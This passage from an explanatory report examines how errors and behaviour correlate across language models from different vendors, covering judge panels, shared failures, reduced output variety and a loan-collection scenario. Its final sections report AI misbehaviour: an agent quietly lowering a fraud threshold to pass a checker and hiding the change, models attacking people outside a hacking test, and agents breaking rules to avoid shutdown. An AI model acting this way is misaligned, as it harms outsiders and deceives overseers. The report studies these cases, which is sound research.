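| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote accuracy |
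|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies had the lowest effective number but the most accurate majority vote. Counting ties as wrong made the small models' vote look somewhat worse than it was, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. The effective number is therefore a poor basis for choosing between panels whose members differ in accuracy.

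The effective number of judges can rise as a panel gets worse. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that wrong majorities came mostly from judges that were easily swayed by the order of the two responses. With 20% of the labels altered, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. When at least three quarters of the judges agreed on a choice, accuracy was 90% with 5% of the labels altered and 79% with 20% altered. The experiment was artificial, but it shows that a lower average correlation after a change doesn't prove that a panel has become safer.

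Ignoring correlation can also make weak evidence look strong. The 1,000 votes that ten judges cast on 100 items are not 1,000 independent observations. In samples of this size, when an analysis by item found no statistically significant difference, an analysis that treated every vote as independent found one up to 28% of the time.

Juries of models from a single family can have much more correlated errors than any of these groups. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models. At 0.94, a jury of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent judges.

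### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen measured the all-wrong rate directly, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models missed the same 17, or 5.2%.

The best model was wrong on 16.4% of the problems, and the other 66 models all failed on about a third of those problems. Among the commercial products that Toups and colleagues studied, the share was often about half, but each product was compared with only two others.

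The all-wrong rate limits what several common ways of combining models can achieve. A *router* sends each question to the model it expects to do best. A *cascade* tries a cheap model first and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. Routers, cascades and votes all return an answer that at least one model gave, so they can't be right when every model is wrong:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − all-wrong rate

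largest possible gain over the best model = best model's error rate − all-wrong rate

On MATH-500, these limits are 94.8% accuracy and a gain of 11.2 percentage points. They don't apply to a system that combines partial solutions into a new answer.

A lender can estimate an upper limit on its own all-wrong rate from past cases whose outcomes it knows. If its three models are never all wrong about the same applicant in a random sample of 300, the lender can be 95% confident that the all-wrong rate for applicants of that kind is below 1%.

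### Predicting joint failure from pairs

Chen also compared the observed 5.2% with what the pairwise correlations would predict. Such a prediction needs an assumption about how the correlations between pairs extend to larger groups. A common choice is the *Gaussian copula*, which Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use to describe errors that language models have in common. It gives every model a hidden score on each question:

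Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

Model j's score on a question combines U, which is the same for all models and is low on questions that are hard for everyone, with ξⱼ, which is specific to model j. Both are random draws from a bell curve. Model j is wrong when its score falls below a cutoff that reproduces its error rate. The analyst sets ρ to match how often pairs of models fail together. The predicted all-wrong rate is the chance that every model's score falls below its cutoff.

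This method predicts an all-wrong rate for the 67 models of 2.1% with one value of ρ for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate value for each pair. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The prediction is exact by design for two models, and the gap between the predicted and observed rates widens as the group grows.

Chen's explanation is that there are some questions no model answers correctly. Suppose these make up 5% of all questions, and each model independently has a 20% chance of error on the rest. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of all questions. Ten models all fail on about 5%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 5%. In a copula with ρ below 1, every model has some chance of being right on every question, so the predicted all-wrong rate approaches zero as the number of models grows.

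Even in the copula, adding models to a vote can reduce its error rate only so far. By Turkmen and colleagues' formula, a vote among an unlimited number of models, each 80% accurate and with ρ = 0.5, would still be wrong on about 12% of questions.

The size of Chen's gap depends on which correlation is used in the copula. The correct input is the correlation between hidden scores, which was 0.78 here. The correlation between errors was only 0.53, and using it by mistake gives a prediction of 0.16%, which makes the excess look thirtyfold. An earlier version of Chen's analysis contained this error.

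The evidence is also limited because it rests on only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that can't read a correct answer, would also produce problems that every model seems to miss. If about ten of the 17 were grading errors of this kind, the excess would disappear. Such errors are plausible because an earlier grading program misstated one model's accuracy by 26 points before Chen replaced it. The group also left out models designed mainly for long reasoning, some of which would probably solve a few of the 17.

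Chen's test on difficult programming problems is less open to the grading objection, because it kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems, or 7.9%, about three times the copula's prediction. Five problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the 90% interval for the ratio, 1.5 to 6.2, doesn't include 1.

### The same questions in another format

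Chen also changed the format of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the original format, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the answer options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, 10 of 79 questions (12.7%) were missed by all 18. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

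Guessing probably explains much of the jump. If none of 18 models knew the answer to a four-option question and each guessed independently, all of them would miss it only 0.6% of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide a knowledge gap that all the models share.

The size of the jump also depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Chen used a panel of five language models as judges. The all-wrong rate is 24.1% if all five must accept an answer for it to count as right, and 3.8% if one is enough. Even the lower figure is above the rate with answer options.

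Removing the answer options changes the task but not the questions or the right answers, so it is at most a partial stand-in for a distribution shift. No one seems to have published a comparison of the number of questions that every language model misses before and after a benchmark's questions are reworded or the facts behind them are updated. It is therefore unclear whether a shift raises the all-wrong rate by more than the models' lower accuracy would explain.

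### When a mixed group helps

A varied group can still do better than one model, especially if its members are about equally good. Chen compared votes among different models, each between 74% and 87% accurate, with votes among repeated answers from the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated answers. When each vote used three answers, the mixed group scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher, and it led in all 60 ways of splitting the answers. On mathematics problems, where the correlation between different models was 0.59, its lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

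Mixing models of unequal quality usually lowered accuracy. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On a hard benchmark, a group's majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member.

A vote can be useful even when a panel has a low effective number of judges. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judges, made up of seven models with three prompts each, to check product information for Amazon. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, not much more than Kohli's panel of nine. The vote was still right on 95.0% of products, more than any individual judge. With three judges, a vote of three different models was 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

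The 95.0% is somewhat inflated because the team accepted a label as correct, without asking an expert, whenever the vote matched the one already assigned by the data-generation process. This happened for 89% of products. An expert later checked 400 of these cases and overturned 3%. None of the 100 unanimous votes in that sample was wrong, whereas 9% of the unanimous votes in Kohli's main test were. Unanimity seems to be better evidence when a task has clear answers than when people disagree about them.

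Li and colleagues looked for better panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing one or two of them. In every case, some swap made the vote more accurate and the panel more diverse. Among these swaps, the ones that increased diversity most raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They replaced judges ranked among the six most accurate with judges ranked fifteenth or lower. The researchers chose the swaps using the same items they used to measure the gains, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

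An ideal selector, which always found a right answer if any model had one, would bring the greatest gains. Real selectors fall far short of this. On a mix of easier benchmarks, an ideal selector could have beaten the best of 15 models by 4.4 percentage points. One router that Chen trained achieved about 9% of that gain, too little to distinguish from zero, and two stronger designs did worse than using the best model every time. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

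On the multiple-choice science questions, an ideal selector would have raised accuracy from 84.6% to 100%. A real selector probably couldn't achieve all of that gain, because among 52 models at least one will nearly always guess right, and a lucky guess looks the same as a wrong one.

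## How varied language models are compared with people

Many decisions that a lender might hand to a language model have no single right answer. When a borrower misses a payment, the lender could allow two more weeks or two more months, and sensible people would disagree. For such decisions, researchers measure how much the answers differ from one another, because counting mistakes can't show how varied they are. They compare models with people because models are taking over choices that many different people used to make. Kohli estimated that even on questions with right answers, a panel of people counts as about twice as many independent judges as a panel of models.

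### One model many times, or many people

A language model picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the model picks the less likely words. A hundred answers from one model all come from the same set of probabilities, even though they may look like a survey of a hundred people.

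A group of several models varies in two ways, because each model's answers vary and the models' averages differ. If every model supplies the same number of answers, the two parts add up:

variance of all answers = average variance within a model + variance of the models' averages

Suppose people say how many extra days they would give a borrower who has missed a payment, and their answers have a standard deviation of 10 days. Each model's answers have a standard deviation of 5 days, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 3 days. The models' pooled answers have a standard deviation of √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 days. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't change this. To match the people, the models' averages would need a standard deviation of about 8.7 days. Both groups could have the same overall average, such as 30 days, despite this difference in spread.

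Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, compared 108 people with Llama 3.3. Both read sentences that used "even" or "only" to hint at someone's ability, then rated that ability from 1 to 5. For the "only" sentences, people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 all 2,400 times. On a smaller set of sentences, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 hardly changed the model's answers. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, a higher temperature will rarely produce a different one.

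Even when a higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied, they may not vary the way people's do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's guesses fall into several groups, depending on how many steps ahead they reason. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, and the largest model chose about 44.4 at every temperature. Where a higher temperature did spread the guesses, it widened an existing cluster without producing the other groups seen among people.

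### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that different models give the same answers to open-ended questions. The team asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times. The team turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

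Answers to different questions typically had a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the wording was also identical. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". In the team's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

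Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the clusters, the baseline and the proposed remedy. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and the weaver in 13.6%, with some responses containing several metaphors. Among responses from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. One idea therefore dominated, followed by many rarer ones. This corrects the description of the clusters but hardly makes the models look more varied. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so it exaggerates how repetitive the models usually are.

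The objection to the baseline matters more, because answers to different questions share no topic, so almost any two sensible answers to one question will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times that share, so some excess similarity remains.

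However, that 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model. The evidence for similarity between vendors is weaker, because the lowest average similarity scores between models are about what answers expressing different ideas would get. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked people the same questions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be similar too. The researchers tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

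Researchers disagree about how to reduce this repetition. Jiang and colleagues tested a sampling method meant to increase variety, found that much of the repetition remained, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method had never been shown to increase variety. They tried rewording the request, for example by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings made the answers more varied by most measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Rewording clearly changes how models phrase their answers, but the evidence that it produces more ideas is weak.

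### The same creative tasks for models and people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compare models with people on other open-ended tasks. They gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two people's answers and between two models' answers, where 0 means the two answers mean the same thing.

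| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| New uses for everyday objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| A chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, and slightly more original on two of the tests, so someone who saw only one model's answers would have no reason to suspect a lack of variety across models. Models still varied less than people when the researchers kept only one-word uses for the objects (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people), so a shared writing style doesn't fully explain the gap. Choosing models from different companies added almost no variety. On a larger set of objects, the average distance was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five Llama models.

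The seven models date from 2024, but newer ones show a similar gap on a simpler task. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used recordings of 106 people who had a minute to name words beginning with F. They told each model a participant's age, education and number of correct words, and asked it to do the task as that person. Together, the people produced 476 different words. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 across its 106 attempts.

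To test whether a mix of models would give more varied answers, Qiu and colleagues picked a random model for each of the 106 participants and repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed groups produced an average of 179 different words, compared with about 117 for the 21 model set-ups examined individually. This was still fewer than the best single model produced and far fewer than the people did. When the researchers compared two models' vocabularies, on average about three quarters of the words in the smaller one also appeared in the larger. A second vendor's model therefore adds some new words, but the first could have given most of the same answers.

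### Games with money at stake

Models from different companies look almost interchangeable on creative tests but not in economic games, at least when players decide how generous or trusting to be. These games are a closer guide to how models might treat a borrower, though a selfish move in a game is not in itself a harmful action.

In a trust game, one player sends some of their points to another, the points triple, and the other player decides how many to return. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard with 82 women who had played in an earlier experiment. In a single round, the people and all three models sent about half their points on average, but the people's standard deviation was twice that of each model. The models also differed slightly from one another, with Claude consistently sending 8–12%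 more than the other two. The models' answers date from late 2023 and early 2024, and vendors have long since replaced those systems.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences between vendors. They used four games about sharing, contributing to a common pot and taking risks, and calculated each player's standard deviation as a share of the range of possible choices. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.054 for GPT-4o, 0.110 for a small Qwen model and 0.218 for a small Llama model. GPT-4o always split its money equally in one game and was always willing to accept as little as $1 in another. DeepSeek-V3 always put half its money in the common pot. In the risk game, GPT-4o and Llama took less risk than people, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen took more.

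With numbers like these, nearly all the variety in a group of the two larger models would come from the difference between vendors. In the days-of-grace example, the models' answers might form two tight clusters, at 20 and 40 days, with hardly any in between. The pooled standard deviation would be about 10 days, as high as the people's, even though the models favored only two distinct policies. A group of models can therefore match people's spread without matching the variety of their choices.

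In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores in games that reward players for coordinating were much closer together, between 0.62 and 0.85.

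An equal mix of those two models would cooperate about 37% of the time, which is also the average that Affonso cites for people playing a single round, even though the two vendors' agents behave very differently. The differences also change across model generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. A lender that chose a backup model because it behaved differently from its main one would have to check again after each upgrade.

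### When it pays to differ

Models might give similar answers because they aren't asked for variety. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 16 models and 301 people. Each had to name something from a broad category, such as a city, a colour or a disease. In one version, players only had to give a valid answer. In another, they were rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and in a third, for differing. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

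| Reward | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| For matching | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The models responded to the reward and often planned in their written reasoning to choose something obscure. But two copies of a model can easily settle on the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Gemma 3 agreed with itself 93% of the time even when it was supposed to differ.

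Pairing different models brought the agreement rate most of the way down to the human level. When the team instead asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, agreement between copies of the same model fell to 12%. Combining the two methods lowered agreement the most, to 3%. So the models had plenty of answers available, and the lack of variety came from how they chose among them. Comparing this 3% with the human rate of 4% is slightly unfair, because the people had no such list to work from.

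Similarity can also lead to worse decisions, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model. In a version by Ballestero and colleagues, half the applicants are highly productive, and CVs and reference letters are equally informative. If two firms' AI agents read different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same ones.

### Where the narrowness comes from

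In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) use the term *generative monoculture* for model outputs that are less varied than the human-written data the model learned from. They compared readers' reviews of 742 books with reviews that models wrote of the same books. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), readers' average scores for individual books covered almost the whole range, while one Llama 2 chat model's averages were mostly above 0.85. Wu and colleagues think the training data probably contained such reader reviews, in which case the model rarely wrote negative reviews despite being trained on many.

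They suspect post-training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people prefer. If reviewers prefer cheerful answers, a model may learn to be cheerful even about a bad book. Vendors who reward similar qualities could push separately built models toward the same answers.

Teo's experiments complicate this explanation. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, Qwen models that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, gave more in the first round than versions that hadn't, but their contributions varied just as much. The result comes from one model family and one game, so it doesn't rule out the effect that Wu and colleagues describe for writing.

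Newer models aren't consistently more or less varied than older ones. When asked for words beginning with F, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 different words, about half as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting Claude models reason before answering reduced their variety, sharply for 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all for 4 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 was more varied with more reasoning, producing 139 different words at low reasoning effort and 158 at high.

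### What users can change

Raising the temperature usually makes models' answers a little more varied. In the experiment with matching and differing, the highest settings reduced agreement between copies of a model, but people were still better at avoiding one another's answers. Asking for creativity increases variety more. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and original and promised $200 for the best score, the average distance between the uses they suggested for objects rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two fifths of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance slightly, to 0.492, so part of the effect may come simply from giving an unusual instruction.

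A *persona*, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, can change behaviour more than switching to another company's model does. In the trust games, telling a model to be selfish or unselfish had about 2 to 2.5 times the effect of switching companies. Two lenders that give the same model different instructions might therefore treat late payers more differently than two lenders that give different models the same instructions.

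Personas don't reliably recreate the variety of real people. Ballestero and colleagues gave their models personas based on the age, job, education and other details of actual participants. Copies of the same model then agreed less often, but different models were no better at avoiding one another's answers.

Combining several changes to the set-up may be the best way to get more varied answers. Teo measured a relative spread of 0.109 for one set-up and 0.179 for a pool of varied set-ups, compared with 0.200 for people. All the models came from one family, so a lender wouldn't necessarily need several vendors to get a wide range of answers, but it would need to check that the extra answers were also good.

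### What low variety means when conditions change

The days-of-grace example shows how low variety can both help and hurt. Suppose the answers from people and from the mixed group of models each follow a bell curve with an average of 30 days, and the standard deviation is 10 days for people and 5.8 days for the models. In ordinary times, 25 to 35 days works well, but after the town's largest employer closes, only borrowers who get at least 50 days recover.

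| | People | Mixed group of models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 25 to 35 days | 38% | 61% |
| Answers of 50 days or more | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Before the closure, the models give a good answer more often than the people do. Afterwards, about 23 in 1,000 people would already be allowing enough time, and others could notice that those people's borrowers were recovering and copy their approach. Among 1,000 answers from the models, probably none would allow enough time, so there would be no good example to copy.

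This assumes that nobody changes their answer when the employer closes. A narrow group can still cope if its members all adjust in the right direction. In the experiment with matching and differing, different models cut their agreement from 36% to 8% when the reward changed, which gives some reason for optimism. But those models were given instructions that described exactly what had changed, and nobody gets such instructions in a recession.

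Repeated games are a harder test because players have to learn from what others do. In the trust games, when one player returned 10% more, people sent about 14% more in the next round. The three models, playing without personas, showed no such increase. In Teo's game with a common pot, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, and no combination of model settings reproduced that decline. These were older or fairly small models. More recent ones can react strongly to a change that is known in advance. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. If several lenders ran all their agents on that model, the agents could all change course on the same day.

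When a question has only one right answer, low variety does no harm and may even help. Wu and colleagues found that programs written by models used a narrower range of methods than those written by people, but were more often correct and efficient. Every lender's model should calculate the same interest on the same loan, both before and during a recession. Variety can be useful in deciding how long to wait for a late payment, because lenders may not know the best answer until some of them have tried it.

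## Whether shared mistakes lead to shared misbehavior

A prediction causes harm only when somebody acts on it. An *AI agent* can act on its own predictions because it has tools for sending messages, changing records or moving money. Models from different vendors often give the same wrong answers on test questions, but several more things have to go wrong before their agents do the same damage in an emergency.

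### From a misreading to a harmful act

Suppose each of the three lenders puts an agent in charge of late payments. A storm floods the computer centre that forwards the town's loan repayments, and the repayments stop arriving. The borrowers have paid as usual, and their credit cards still work. If all three agents mistake the missing payments for defaults and freeze the cards, thousands of people won't be able to buy food or fuel. The table lists what has to happen for the shared mistake to have this result.

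| What has to happen | How it can fail | Varied set-ups | Similar set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents take the missing payments for defaults | C's agent reads the flood warning | 50% | 50% |
| The misreading affects what each agent does | B's agent waits five days for any late payment, whatever the reason | 60% | 90% |
| All three choose to freeze cards | One agent offers borrowers more time | 50% | 90% |
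| All three have permission to freeze cards | C's agent can only recommend it | 50% | 90% |
| Nothing stops them | A limit on freezes per hour alerts A's staff | 40% | 80% |
| **All three freeze the cards** | | **3%** | **29%** |

The percentages are invented, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened. The agents are equally likely to share the mistake in both columns, but joint harm is about ten times as likely when the lenders' set-ups are similar. Lenders could end up with similar set-ups just by keeping their vendors' default settings. Language models' answers to open-ended questions also vary less than people's, which makes agents more likely to choose the same response.

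*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar chain to AI models used inside the companies that build them. In that chain, harm requires means, motive and opportunity together. Opportunity includes the model's permissions and how closely people monitor it, and a lender controls both even if it knows nothing about how the vendor trained the model.

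### A mistake or an unwanted goal

The agents could also freeze the cards without misreading anything. If training rewarded them for keeping losses low, they might freeze the cards even after being told about the flood, because borrowers who can't spend can't run up more debt. The information would correct a mistake, but it wouldn't change this goal.

A lender can't tell which kind of agent it has from good performance in ordinary conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A tester can see the difference only by moving the coin. The lenders can run an equivalent test by showing each agent the flood notice and checking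 whether it still freezes cards.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit task in which an agent acted in a way that better information probably wouldn't have prevented. The agent, built on OpenAI's o3, had to find suspicious transactions in a list, and a checking program rejected its report because it flagged too few. The agent lowered the threshold for a high-value transaction from 10,000 to 1,000, eventually passed the check, and didn't mention the change when asked how it had done the task. The example comes from a contest for provoking misbehaviour and involves only one model, so it doesn't show how often other vendors' agents would do the same.

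### What would count as evidence

Similar average rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence that agents misbehave in the same situations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine companies in 904 scenarios where behaving well had a drawback, such as having to admit an error. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell short of a good score in 10.0% of the scenarios, and GPT-5.2 in 12.9%. As with error rates, these averages are consistent with both models falling short together in anywhere from none to 10.0% of the scenarios. If their failures were independent, the overlap would be about 1.3%.

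The evidence for shared misbehaviour is stronger if the models misbehave in the same scenarios. Petrova and Burden published their scores for individual scenarios, so anyone can count the overlap. Agents can behave differently each time they face the same scenario, so a good test runs each agent through each scenario several times. Littlewood and Miller's formula for programs then also applies to agents, using each agent's rate of misbehaviour in a scenario in place of difficulty.

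Misbehaviour at the same time in real use would be even stronger evidence, because it would mean that the agents' permissions and safeguards had also failed together. To show this, an analyst needs dated records from several companies and an estimate of how often incidents coincide by chance. If two vendors' agents independently cause serious incidents on 2% of days each, both will do so on the same day about once in seven years. Several such days in one year would suggest a common cause. That cause might be an outside event, such as a storm, rather than any similarity between the agents, just as hard questions can make unrelated models fail together.

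### Twenty-four models under pressure

*Pressure Reveals Character* reports that models which behave well in one way tend to behave well in others. Petrova and Burden sorted its scenarios into 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty under social pressure and acceptance of shutdown. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 50. The combination of behaviours that best captured the differences between models accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next best for 7.8%. The researchers call the first combination a general alignment factor, where *alignment* means how far a model acts as people intend.

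A common factor shows that a model's score on one behaviour helps predict its scores on others, but not that two models fail in the same scenarios. The method doesn't detect weaknesses that all the models share, because it compares each model with the average for each behaviour. If every model had scored half a point lower on privacy, the correlations would have been the same. The analysis also left out 27 scenarios in which all 24 models received identical scores, which would include any that they all failed equally badly.

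Judging by category averages, 14 of the 24 models, including the top three, did worst on robustness, which covers deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. If each model's weakest category were picked at random from the six, robustness would be the weakest for only about four models. Models from many vendors may therefore be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure, although the robustness scenarios may just have been harder.

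The factor may partly reflect ability, since models' scores on it correlated at 0.72 with a general index of their capabilities. Petrova and Burden also point out that developers may train their models for many kinds of good behaviour at once. A well-trained model would then score well on all of them, even if the behaviours had nothing else in common.

### An attack that other models continued

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions in the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other models would do the same.

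The researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before a harmful step and asked each model to continue from there, in a simulation without internet access. Some versions of the summary included as many as 16 added clarifications, which indicated that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including models from both companies, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never continued.

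Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to harm outsiders to finish its task, more than it was confused about who they were. After about four clarifications it usually gave the right answer about the harm, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model complete its task, but they have little direct evidence about the training.

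The other models are harder to interpret. When the team asked whether the target was real, instead of whether the attack would do harm, only Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. OpenAI's models may have continued partly because they misjudged who the target was. If so, the same harmful act had different causes in different vendors' models.

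The team then tried eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Each model had an authorised target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider, and the reason it most often gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Vendor | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
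| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

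Six of the eight models attempted an attack at least once, so the behavior in the July incident wasn't unique to one product. But the rates don't show how often two models would attack in the same scenario. For Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, that could be anything from 0% to 32%. Models can also have the same rate for different reasons. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the obstacles were removed.

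GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had started, although Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted one in the new scenarios. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the difference is that the models took over a plan already in progress, with some of the practical obstacles removed. If lender B's agent takes over a case halfway through as a backup, it may likewise continue a harmful plan that it wouldn't have started. The lender could reduce this risk by giving B's agent the original facts instead of A's summary.

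These rates come from simulations. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may behave differently in real use. Newer Anthropic models more often wrote that they suspected a test of their alignment, which could explain some of their good behaviour. The scenarios also all involved hacking exercises, which have little in common with late loan payments.

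Real incidents in 2026 involved models from at least four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The companies' disclosures from July to September came close together, but this tends to happen when one incident prompts other companies to check their own records. Several of the incidents arose in security tests, which give agents unusual permissions and a reason to attack something. The incidents are evidence that different companies' agents can misbehave in similar situations, but not that one event would make them all misbehave at once.

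### Vendors and versions that behave differently

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between vendors. The researchers put ten models in 16 simulated dilemmas, with about 25 runs of each. In half, an agent could break a rule to serve somebody's interests, and in the other half, it could break one to avoid being shut down. Each agent could choose from equal numbers of acceptable and harmful actions, and the researchers recorded whether it ended the task with a harmful one.

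The models misbehaved in 22% to 98% of runs, and they also differed in how they did it. OpenAI's GPT models tended to prepare the harmful act in several steps in the loyalty dilemmas, where they were serving somebody's interests, but to act at once when facing shutdown. Wang and colleagues describe model families as having opposite tendencies in the two kinds of dilemma. This reversal is more about how the models misbehaved than how often, since the average rate was 75% in the loyalty dilemmas and 73% in the shutdown ones.

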